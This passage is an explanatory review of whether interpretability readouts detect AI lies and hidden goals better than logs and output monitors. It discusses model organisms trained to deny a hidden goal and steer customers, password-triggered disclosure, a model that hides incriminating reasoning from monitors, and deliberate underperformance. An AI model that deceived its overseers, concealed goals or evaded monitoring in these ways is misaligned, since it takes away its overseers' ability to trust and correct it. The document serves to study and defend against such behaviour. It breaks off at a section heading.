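# Whether interpretability readouts add signal beyond ordinary logs and output evaluations of AI systems

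## Internal readouts, ordinary logs and output evaluations

People who evaluate AI language models mostly judge them by what they write and do. They run output evaluations, which score only a model's answers or actions, and they read the model's ordinary logs, which contain prompts, replies, tool calls and results, plus the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) where the developer keeps it. They can also compute a readout, which is a score or description derived from the model's internal workings. A readout's added signal is how much it improves an evaluator's judgment over the best available use of the logs alone.

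*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares two models that, when asked, both deny having the same hidden goal, such as steering customers toward one company. Researchers trained the goal into only one of them, so only that model is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, and a reader of the logs has no basis for treating the models differently. A classifier applied to the models' activations nevertheless told them apart almost perfectly. Whether an evaluator should change their conclusion because of the classifier's result depends on what other evidence they have and how often the classifier flags an honest model.

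### What there is to read inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, or words and pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the tokens before it. The intermediate lists are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

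A transcript therefore corresponds to a grid of activations, with one list for every layer at every token, and anyone reading the grid has to choose which layers and tokens to use. Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers, evenly spaced between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and only the tokens of the last exchange. Their simplest classifiers use a single token. Each pass produces only one new token, so most of what the model computes does not appear in the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives this as a central motive for the whole family of methods, since activations may hold information that the text does not show.

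A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as lying. The simplest kind, p = σ(w·h + b), multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant b, and converts the total into a probability. Its training data are labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also train larger probes that read many layers and tokens at once. They often append a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe with "Yes." and then "No." filled in as the reply, and take the difference between the two scores. A probe detects whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property it was meant to detect.

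Sparse autoencoder features are easier to inspect than raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each entry, or feature, by looking at the text that activates it. In a preliminary comparison on the tool use of AI agents, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) found that probes on raw activations predicted more accurately than probes on sparse features, but kept the features because an auditor can examine them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves", so people still have to interpret the output.

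The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, applies it to an activation from a middle layer, and lists the most probable tokens. Researchers often try it on a model organism, a model that they train to have a known hidden behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) scores the lens by how much probability it gives to tokens related to the planted behavior, counting only the top 100 tokens.

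Gradient attribution measures how much a model's output would change if one piece of the input changed slightly. It takes the derivative of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", with respect to the numbers that represent each input token. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score each field of a short form, so that an auditor can see which fields drove a decision. Circuit tracing is a related but more elaborate method that follows the influence through features inside the model.

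Activation verbalizers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words or answer questions about them. Examples include activation oracles and the natural language autoencoder, which is rewarded for descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the activation. Training can also make a verbalizer less reliable, so when it fails to mention something, the fault may lie with the verbalizer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that stopped naming a hidden concept after fine-tuning on activations from a model that concealed it, although a linear probe could still find the concept inside the oracles.

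### What an evaluator can have without internals

"Beyond the logs" means little until one knows which logs. An evaluator who never touches an activation may hold any of the following:

- The final answer alone, which is enough to score most benchmarks.
- The full transcript with tool calls and results. A model that misreports what a tool returned gives itself away here.
- The chain of thought, if the model writes one and the developer keeps and shares it.
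- Repeated samples, with the wording or the pressure varied between them. To establish what a model believes, Hollinsworth and colleagues keep only questions that it answers the same way in ten runs out of ten, then add a hint that pushes it toward another answer.
- Output probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write the tokens it did not write. These allow a self-report score: how much more probability the model gives to admitting something than to denying it.

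*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into coarser classes. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the right to fine-tune, and grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Output probabilities count as grey-box but don't require activations, so a gain already available from them is not a reason to read internals. This matters in the opening case, where the self-report score and the probe had about the same median performance across eight models with hidden goals.

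Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare several levels of access by testing a chain-of-thought judge, a classifier on output probabilities and two activation probes on the same lies. Many comparisons cover fewer levels. The text monitors in *Telling FIBS* are language models that read an agent's log and give a suspicion score. They see neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, so a probe that outperforms them has only outperformed monitors limited to actions and replies. Professional auditors also face such limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare GPT-6 Astra's remarks about being tested with those of the older GPT-5.5.

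### Scoring a detector

In a hypothetical test, a detector gives a suspicion score to each of 110 answers, of which 10 are lies and 100 are honest. Four of the lies score above every honest answer. The other six score below the ten highest-scoring honest answers but above the remaining 90.

AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten lies and 100 honest answers make 1,000 pairs. Four of the lies score above all 100 honest answers and the other six score above 90 each, so the AUROC is (4 × 100 + 6 × 90) / 1,000 = 0.94.

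The detector looks worse when measured by recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If the evaluator allows false alarms on 1% of honest answers, which is one answer here, the detector catches only the four top-scoring lies, so recall is 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, is then (40% + 99%) / 2 = 69.5%. If the evaluator lowers the threshold enough to catch all ten lies, the detector also flags ten honest answers, but balanced accuracy rises to 95%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never raises an alarm is right on 100 of the 110 answers, or 91%, while its balanced accuracy is 50%.

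All these figures describe one detector. AUROC is useful for testing whether the signal exists at all, but a team that monitors agents all day cares about recall at a low false-positive rate, since even a 1% rate produces 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 honest steps. The choice of metric can change how large a readout's advantage looks. On one agent that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for sabotage, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more bad steps than a text monitor at a 1% false-positive rate, although the AUROCs of probes and monitors were much closer.

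### What a readout could add

The most ambitious claim for a readout is that it supplies information missing from the logs, as with the two denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when a judge can detect it from the transcript alone, and introspective when the judge must know something more about the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states formally that a monitor that reads internals can beat a transcript monitor only on questions that can be answered from the internals but not from the transcript.

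That boundary concerns what the text settles in principle, but actual monitors miss things, so a readout may extract the same information more accurately. For example, when an agent copies a confidential file, the log contains the command. A probe may catch the copying where a text monitor missed it, but the information was already in the log. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* presents nine tasks on which a GPT-5.2 text monitor does poorly on unfamiliar data. Probes often did better, but so did a simple count of word frequencies, which uses no internals. On those tasks, at least part of the monitor's shortfall came from failing to use information that was in the text.

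A probe needs less compute than a text monitor because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway, while a text monitor has to run a second language model over the log. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its external deployment and reports a "significant compute cost". A probe that performs only as well as such a monitor could still be worth installing, or could be used to select which logs the monitor reads.

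These benefits require different evidence. A more accurate or cheaper text monitor can eliminate a readout's advantage in accuracy or cost, respectively. Neither improvement helps when the log lacks the answer, in which case the evaluator needs either a different log, perhaps with more samples or a better question, or access to the model's internals.

### The argument for internal access, and the reply

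In 2024, when publicly known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, Casper and colleagues argued that such access was not enough. They argued that there are too many possible inputs to search, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A finite set of queries can find failures but not rule them out. When models are asked to explain their decisions, their explanations tend not to reflect how they reached them. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

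The paper's example for readouts is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. Querying the model can only find instances of it. The paper argues that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had revealed conservative or liberal leanings, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not pander along those lines. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a linear probe detects only what the model represents linearly, and the model could encode the user's politics in other ways. A successful probe would also prove little, because a model can represent a user's politics without pandering to them. The paper is also a survey of techniques, and much of its case rests on stronger attacks and fine-tuning, which need internal access but are not readouts.

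FAR.AI's deception team (2026) makes a more recent version of the argument in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The team trained a model to always use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having this goal unless the questioner supplies a password. The team points out that if a model always denies its secret, its outputs may contain no evidence for a text monitor. That is true when the model is asked about its goal, but anyone who reads a wider log that includes a handful of its physics answers will see the word in each of them.

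The reply to Casper and colleagues starts with what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If prompting alone could have recovered the behavior, an apparent gain from an internal tool may reflect only better questioning. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules over ten fields, then asked an AI agent to predict new decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of one tool. When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. The rules are simple and the models have only about two billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems. They do show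 that the benefit of internal tools can depend heavily on whether the model's own explanation is trustworthy.

### Why the question presses now

For models that reason in writing, the obvious way to make better use of outputs is to read the reasoning, but it has begun to become less informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

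According to the system card, OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what the model had done, and varied what the monitor could see. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when it saw only the chain of thought and when it saw the full record. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, though in one test this was only because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, except on two sets of tasks. A separate test asked models to obey an instruction about the form or content of their reasoning. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

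OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. However, the shorter reasoning also appeared in tests without that instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers also worried that Astra's looped architecture, which sends text through the same layers repeatedly, would set a precedent for models whose reasoning no human can read. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

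When the chain of thought is empty, an evaluator has only the model's actions to judge, and OpenAI notes that these often don't show whether the model made an honest mistake or underperformed deliberately. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. It also says that, beyond some limit, it will not accept further loss of monitorability unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes.

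## When a model's internals can show what its logs do not

Activation monitoring can make up for missing reasoning only if activations contain information that the rest of the record lacks. There is a simple argument that they do not. A model's activations depend on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the tokens it processes, so anyone who has both can rerun the model on the same text and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

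Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave a formal version of this objection. They were writing about linguistics, where researchers trained probes to find properties such as a word's part of speech in the activations of BERT, an early language model. Their measure of information is Shannon's. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about an answer Y, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is how much of that uncertainty a perfect reasoner loses on seeing X. For any function t,

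I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

which means that computing something from X cannot add to what X already reveals about Y. This is the data processing inequality. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they cannot reveal more about a part of speech than the sentence does. Different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so one could in principle also work back from the activations to the sentence, and the two hold exactly the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and called for a formal definition of how easy a property is to extract.

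Let T be the full text that a model processed, W its weights and Z its activations. Since W and T determine Z, I(Y; Z | W, T) = 0, meaning that the activations add no information about any variable Y beyond what the weights and text already provide. This describes an evaluator who has the weights, every token and unlimited computing power, and few evaluators have all three.

### Readers who do not have the weights

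In the BERT studies everyone knows the weights, and the question is about the sentence. An evaluator usually asks about the model, for example whether it has a hidden goal, and the weights are part of what the evaluator doesn't know. The relevant quantity is then

I(Y; Z | T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T, Z),

which can be as large as all the uncertainty that the transcript leaves. It was large for the two models that denied the same hidden goal, since a probe could tell them apart.

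An auditor who does have the weights can recompute the activations from the log, but that auditor already has access to the model's internals. The objection that activations add nothing therefore holds only when the auditor has the weights as well as the log. Even then, if the log leaves out the chain of thought or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the auditor would compute different activations from the ones that occurred.

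Researchers can also deliberately produce two different internal states with the same transcript. A draft by Kevin Denamganaï, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proposes adding a vector to the activations while the model processes a fixed text. The vector might push the model toward a particular persona. A monitor that sees only the text could do no better than chance at telling the two states apart, so a monitor that does better must be using the activations. The experimenter would still have to check separately that the vector produced the intended state.

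### Information that a reader cannot use

A reader may have all the information needed to work out an answer and still be unable to. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted text is as informative about the sender's plans as the plain text, even though it is close to useless to an actual reader.

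Xu and colleagues replace the perfect reasoner with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that a particular reader can use. V might contain all linear classifiers, or all neural networks of a given size. Each rule f takes an observation x and gives a probability f(y|x) to every possible answer y. It can also ignore the observation and predict from a blank, written ∅. The uncertainty that remains after the reader sees X is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can reach:

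H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y|x)].

A rule that always gives the right answer a probability of one half pays one bit each time, and a rule that is certain and right pays nothing. Usable information is the reduction in this penalty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible rule. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality can fail because computation can make an answer easier to reach, as decryption does for the encrypted message.

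The same thing can happen with an agent's log. Suppose a tool reports that a payment succeeded or failed, the agent tells the user that it succeeded or failed, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent has misreported when the two reports disagree. A linear classifier that takes the reports as separate inputs cannot use them to predict a mismatch, because neither report alone is evidence of one and no weighted sum of the two separates matches from mismatches. Its best prediction is a probability of one half for each answer, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If an activation inside the agent records whether the reports disagree, the same classifier can use it to remove nearly all of that uncertainty. The log already contained this information, and a text monitor that can compare two lines would have found it there. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains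 that a computed feature "can only make existing information more usable".

Information in a model's activations can also be hard to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property, but little of it is usable if the property is encoded in a highly nonlinear way. A more flexible probe may still succeed where a linear one fails.

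### Measuring what a readout adds to a baseline

Subtracting the score of a detector that uses the logs from the score of one that uses a readout can mislead an evaluator about what the readout adds to the logs. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can happen.

Suppose a text monitor correctly judges 80 of 100 cases and guesses on the other 20, while a readout correctly judges those 20 and guesses on the other 80. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the monitor alone scores 90% on average and the readout alone scores 60%. An evaluator who has both, and knows which to trust on each case, scores 100%, so the readout adds 10 points even though its own score is 30 points lower than the monitor's.

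Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline B together with the readout R, and another on B with a row of zeros in place of R. The difference in performance is

Perf(B, R) − Perf(B, 0).

If performance is the negative of the average penalty defined above, this difference estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R).

When B is the best available use of the logs, this is the readout's added signal in bits.

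Conditional probing changed some conclusions about language models. In ELMo, an early model with two layers that take a word's context into account, subtracting a baseline of the word itself gave 0.20 bits of extra information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent drop between the layers arose because the word itself was harder to recover from the second layer, which doesn't matter to someone who already has the word. In another model, RoBERTa, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part not available from the word persisted into much deeper layers. For sentiment and the names of people and places, conditioning did not change the trends in RoBERTa.

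The result still depends on the choice of V, which Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave open. If the evaluator's text monitor is weak, a readout may add a lot simply by doing computation that the monitor can't. If V includes every rule, the added signal is the Shannon quantity I(Y; R | B). This is zero when the logs determine the answer, as they do in the payment example, but can be positive when the answer depends on weights that the evaluator doesn't have.

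### Which claims a transcript settles

Denamganaï offers a way to separate these cases without choosing a particular reader. Let π be one run of a model, including its weights, its input and the computation, and let A(π) be the set of all claims that are true of that run. A monitor sees only X(π), which might be the transcript, some activations or a probe's score. After it observes a value x, the run could be any π′ for which X(π′) = x. The monitor's input settles the claims that are true of all these runs:

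A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }.

A transcript that shows a user asking about trademarks settles the claim that the user did so, because the claim is true of every run with that transcript. The claim that the model has a hidden goal may be true of some of those runs and false of others, in which case the transcript doesn't settle it. An input such as a transcript rules out a claim if it settles that the claim is false.

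Now compare a monitor that reads only the transcript T with one that reads T and the activations Z. Every run that matches both the observed transcript t and the observed activations z also matches t. The runs that remain possible for the second monitor are therefore a subset of those that remain possible for the first. A claim that is true throughout the larger set must be true throughout the subset, so

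A_T(t) ⊆ A_(T,Z)(t, z).

A claim that the transcript settles stays settled when internals are added. An ideal transcript reader already judges every claim in A_T(t) correctly and with certainty, so a monitor that reads both the transcript and the internals can beat it only on claims that the transcript leaves open.

The proof holds only if the second monitor has the transcript as well as the activations. A monitor that reads only activations can do worse than one that reads the transcript, because an activation need not preserve every detail of the input. This can affect activation verbalizers, which may work from a single activation. The draft's experiment tests a verbalizer on claims that a reader could confirm or refute from the conversation, so it could not have shown an advantage over reading the conversation.

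Denamganaï goes further and says that the second monitor can outperform the first only on claims that its own input settles and the transcript does not, which is too narrow if the monitor gives probabilities. Suppose a readout raises the probability that a model is lying from 50% to 97%. The model could still be honest, so the claim is not settled, but the evaluator is much better informed. Most probes are useful in this way, so an advantage is possible wherever the transcript leaves a claim open.

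The result is also about ideal readers. A limited reader can still gain from a readout on settled claims, as the linear classifier did in the payment example. A readout is not guaranteed to help with open claims. Denamganaï's review of earlier work includes Liars' Bench, a test of lie detectors on seven kinds of lie. Every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal.

### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

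Hollinsworth and colleagues draw a similar line for lies. They avoid the word "deception", which usually implies intent, and look for knowing falsehoods, in which a model's final reply asserts something that the model believes is false. The assertion could even be true, as long as the model believes otherwise. To decide what a model believes, they accept any of the following as evidence:

- The context contains clear evidence for the fact, such as a tool result that states it.
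- The model gives one answer under neutral conditions and another when the context contains some pressure or incentive to do so.
- The model did well on training data that it could not have predicted without absorbing the fact.

A falsehood is contextual if the context contains the evidence, and introspective otherwise. Falsehoods about well-known facts are a borderline case, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call pseudo-contextual. If a model gives the wrong capital of France, a judge can safely assume that any competent model has learned the right answer.

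In Denamganaï's terms, the transcript is enough to identify contextual falsehoods but not introspective ones. These terms don't fit exactly, because Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that a model believes what its context clearly shows. They would therefore give the same label to a model that overlooked a tool result and one that read the result and lied about it. The transcript may not show which happened, because the difference lies in the model's internals.

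Contextual falsehoods are also easier to label, because the label doesn't depend on which model wrote them. Researchers can collect examples easily and reuse them to train probes for many models, while labeling introspective falsehoods requires work on each model. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts with contextual labels, and the probes carried over to most of their introspective tests.

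One of those tests uses a model organism built so that the same denial could be a lie in one context and honest in another. The system prompt labels the user as an enterprise or a free customer. When enterprise customers ask about GPUs, the chips that run AI models, the model steers them toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. For free customers, it behaves like the original model. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal. The team suggests that only the enterprise denial is a lie, since the persona that free customers talk to may not "believe" that it has the goal. Someone reading the log could see the customer label and still not know that it changes the model's behavior.

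### A worked example with two models

Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal, and it is equally likely to be lying or honest. If it would write the same words in either case, the text T leaves H(Y|T) = 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, whether the denial is a lie.

The evaluator also has a probe that flags 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials, the rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues report for one such pair of models. If half of 200 denials were lies, the probe would flag 94 lies and 3 honest denials, so 96.9% of the flagged denials would be lies. Of the 103 denials it didn't flag, 6 would be lies, or 5.8%.

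If a claim has probability p, the remaining uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This comes to 0.199 bits after a flag and 0.320 bits when there is no flag. A flag occurs 48.5% of the time, so the average is

0.485 × 0.199 + 0.515 × 0.320 ≈ 0.26 bits.

The probe has removed about 0.74 of the original bit of uncertainty. Its full score may be more informative, because reducing a score to a yes-or-no flag can discard information.

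The result depends on the prior. If only one model in 100 were lying, the evaluator would start with 0.081 bits of uncertainty and the flag would remove 0.042 bits. Only 24% of flagged denials would be lies.

### More testing as an alternative

The bit in this example is missing from one transcript, but an evaluator can usually collect more transcripts. The weights affect how a model responds to every prompt, so each new response is evidence about the weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues rely on this when they ask a model again under neutral conditions to find out what it believes. A judge who sees ten transcripts may easily spot a lie that would be introspective if the judge saw only one.

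Such evidence can be strong. The Bird Labs model recommended Bird Labs for 158 of 159 GPU questions from enterprise customers and for none of 159 from free customers. If an evaluator had to distinguish a model that recommended Bird Labs at the enterprise rate from an equally likely model that never did, the answer to one GPU question would remove about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, more than the probe removed in the worked example. The evaluator could also ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compute the self-report score from its output probabilities. With each detector's threshold set to flag no more than 2% of honest answers, the self-report score caught 226 of the Bird Labs model's 255 lies, and the probe caught 240.

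Behavioral tests work only if the evaluator tries the right inputs. Someone who tested the Bird Labs model only as a free customer, or never mentioned GPUs, would miss the goal. The model also discloses the goal if the user supplies a password that an auditor would be unlikely to guess. These cases illustrate Casper and colleagues' point about the number of possible inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues, however, asked their models about specific hidden goals and then applied the probe to the denials. An evaluator who suspects a goal precisely enough to ask about it may also know enough to test for the behavior directly.

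If D stands for the results of all the further tests that the evaluator could reasonably run, the information that activations add is

H(Y|T, D) − H(Y|T, D, Z).

An interpretability readout adds almost no signal if a few ordinary questions expose the behavior. It can add a lot if the behavior appears only on rare inputs that the evaluator is unlikely to try, provided the model's activations reveal the goal behind the behavior on inputs the evaluator does try.

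## Choosing test cases whose right answer is known

To measure how much a readout adds, an experimenter needs test cases with known right answers, and the choice of cases can determine the result in advance. If the right answer can always be worked out from the transcript, a good enough text monitor will score perfectly and the readout can't improve on it.

A test set can also fail because its labels depend on a belief the model may not hold. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. If training changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex, the label is wrong, and a probe that finds no lie is correct. A probe that reports a lie may have detected some other trace of the fine-tuning.

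Wrong labels also limit the scores. If a third of the supposed lies are honest answers, a perfect detector will seem to miss a third of the lies, and its measured balanced accuracy will be 83%.

### Instructed lying

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to tell it to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a test called Varied Deception from trivia questions. Each question appears once with a system prompt that encourages honesty and once with one that induces lying through pressure, roleplay or a direct order. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which left about 5,000 samples. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stick to its story if the user challenges it.

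This method assumes that the model still believes its neutral answer while it follows the prompt, and that it is doing more than playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questions both assumptions. In one example, from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture, then assured him that everything was secure. MASK's rules count this answer as dishonest, but an actor who says something false on stage is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in deployment, the larger and newer ones mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real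 users. The question itself may have made the models suspicious.

Trivia has another drawback for measuring added signal. The model can answer every question in the test, so a text monitor could do very well just by flagging wrong answers. Cooney and colleagues told their text judge not to count sincere mistakes as lies. On Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no reasoning before it answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for one of the probes. Much of that gap would probably disappear if the judge checked the facts.

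### A neutral answer, then pressure

A lie is harder to dismiss as roleplay when nobody told the model to lie. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' hint test, the hint is an answer key to a multiple-choice question. They discard replies that mention the key, and sample each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. This leaves 197 to 601 questions per model. Because every question has both kinds of answer, a detector can't succeed merely by recognizing topics on which the model lies more often.

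The method assumes that the model's belief stays the same under pressure. But an answer key is also evidence about the answer, so a model that switches answers may have changed its belief too. The team requires ten identical answers beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Smith and colleagues found a prompt that seems to have changed a model's belief. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept to this identity unless they gave it convincing contrary evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who labeled "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini says otherwise elsewhere could be mislabeling a sincere statement.

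Liars' Bench uses a different kind of pressure. In one setting, the user says that a correct answer to a virology question will help them build a bioweapon. Smith and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on an early version of this setting, which its creators have since toned down. The model often gave a wrong multiple-choice answer and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, so these responses are doubtful examples of deception.

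The answer key for these questions is also unreliable, so a model that answers correctly can be labeled as lying. When Cooney and colleagues checked the key with a model that does not refuse harmful questions, that model disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the samples labeled as lies by Llama 3.3 70B and 13% of those labeled as honest.

### Training in a hidden belief

Two models denied having the same hidden goal. No one could tell from the transcript which one was lying, but the experimenters knew which one they had trained to have the goal. Training shapes what a model does, though, so an experimenter also has to show that the model believes it has the goal.

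Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what they expect the other player to conclude. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell a reflex from a plan, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behavior adapts. For example, a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may understand that it is misleading its owner, or may have learned only that whining works. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, the second explanation seems more likely.

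Researchers can try to implant a belief more directly by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that describe a world in which some claim is true. This doesn't always work, especially when the claim is implausible, so they still have to test whether the model believes it. Training the model to conceal the belief makes this test harder because it removes the behavior that would confirm the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect the model's other answers. For example, a model may deny knowing the user's gender but still tailor its advice to it.

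### Using existing censorship

Models from Chinese developers make false statements that no experimenter planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they encode the facts but have learned to suppress them.

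The team had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics. They sampled five answers per question from Qwen3-32B and chose 100 questions with the least accurate answers, limiting how many came from any one topic. They used ten for tuning and 90 for testing. To establish the correct answers, they used GPT-4.1-mini, which is similar in ability to Qwen3-32B and answers these questions accurately. They split 20 of its answers to each question into separate facts, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them. This gave more than 1,500 facts.

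The labels are valid only if Qwen knows the particular fact it contradicts. An occasional truthful answer is evidence that it does, but GPT-4.1-mini may know details that Qwen does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same 90 questions and keep only answers that a judge rates as almost certainly false or almost certainly true. Dropping the borderline answers makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

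Most of these facts are public, so an uncensored text monitor can check them. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the evaluator has only Chinese models, which they say would not flag the falsehoods. But when Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3, a censored model, to classify its own answers, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Unless newer models differ, a readout can improve accuracy only slightly here, although a probe would take less compute.

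### Steering a model while the transcript stays fixed

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes a steering test in which a text monitor performs at chance by design, but only while the transcript stays fixed. Once the model writes a continuation, the new text may reveal the model's state. The draft suggests using such continuations to confirm that the model adopted the intended persona.

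Steering makes the right answer certain, but it also makes the test case less realistic. An activation verbalizer could fail simply because steered activations may look unlike anything it saw in training. A success is ambiguous too, because a probe might detect the added vector and not the persona. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size to the comparison cases would help separate these explanations.

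In a more natural version, the experimenter gives the model a persona in its instructions and deletes those instructions from the monitor's copy of the log. But the intention then enters as text, so an evaluator with the full log could read it. The draft describes fine-tuned model organisms as the closest to misalignment that arises on its own, although the experimenter is less sure what the training instilled in them.

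### Whether such models lie at all

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A detector that works on reflexive responses may not work on planned deception, because the two may have nothing in common inside the model.

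Their difficulty is attributing beliefs and goals. They say a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. This works fairly well for a dog, since an observer can assume it wants food and infer what it believes from where it looks. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt. In a plain conversation, its only actions are more statements, so when two of them conflict, neither is obviously the one it believes.

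Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient:

- Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as Hollinsworth's team does. They no longer need to establish what the model wants, but they still need to know what it believes.
- Labels can come from the chain of thought. These are clear when the model writes down its intention to deceive, but they count every unwritten deception as honest. A detector that passes such a test may respond only to talk of deception.
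- Agents that misreport their work in realistic settings take actions that can contradict their words. Those settings also allow more innocent explanations.
- A detector trained on simple lies may turn out to generalize to strategic ones. Without a confirmed strategic case, nobody can check.

How damaging this is depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one useful tool in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they can support claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some goal. For the weak hope, it may be enough to know that researchers trained a goal into the model and that the model pursues it. A readout that separates this model from one without the goal is useful even if it detects something other than lying. The strong hope requires evidence about what the model believes, so the objections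 apply to it in full.

### Lie detectors on models with verified beliefs

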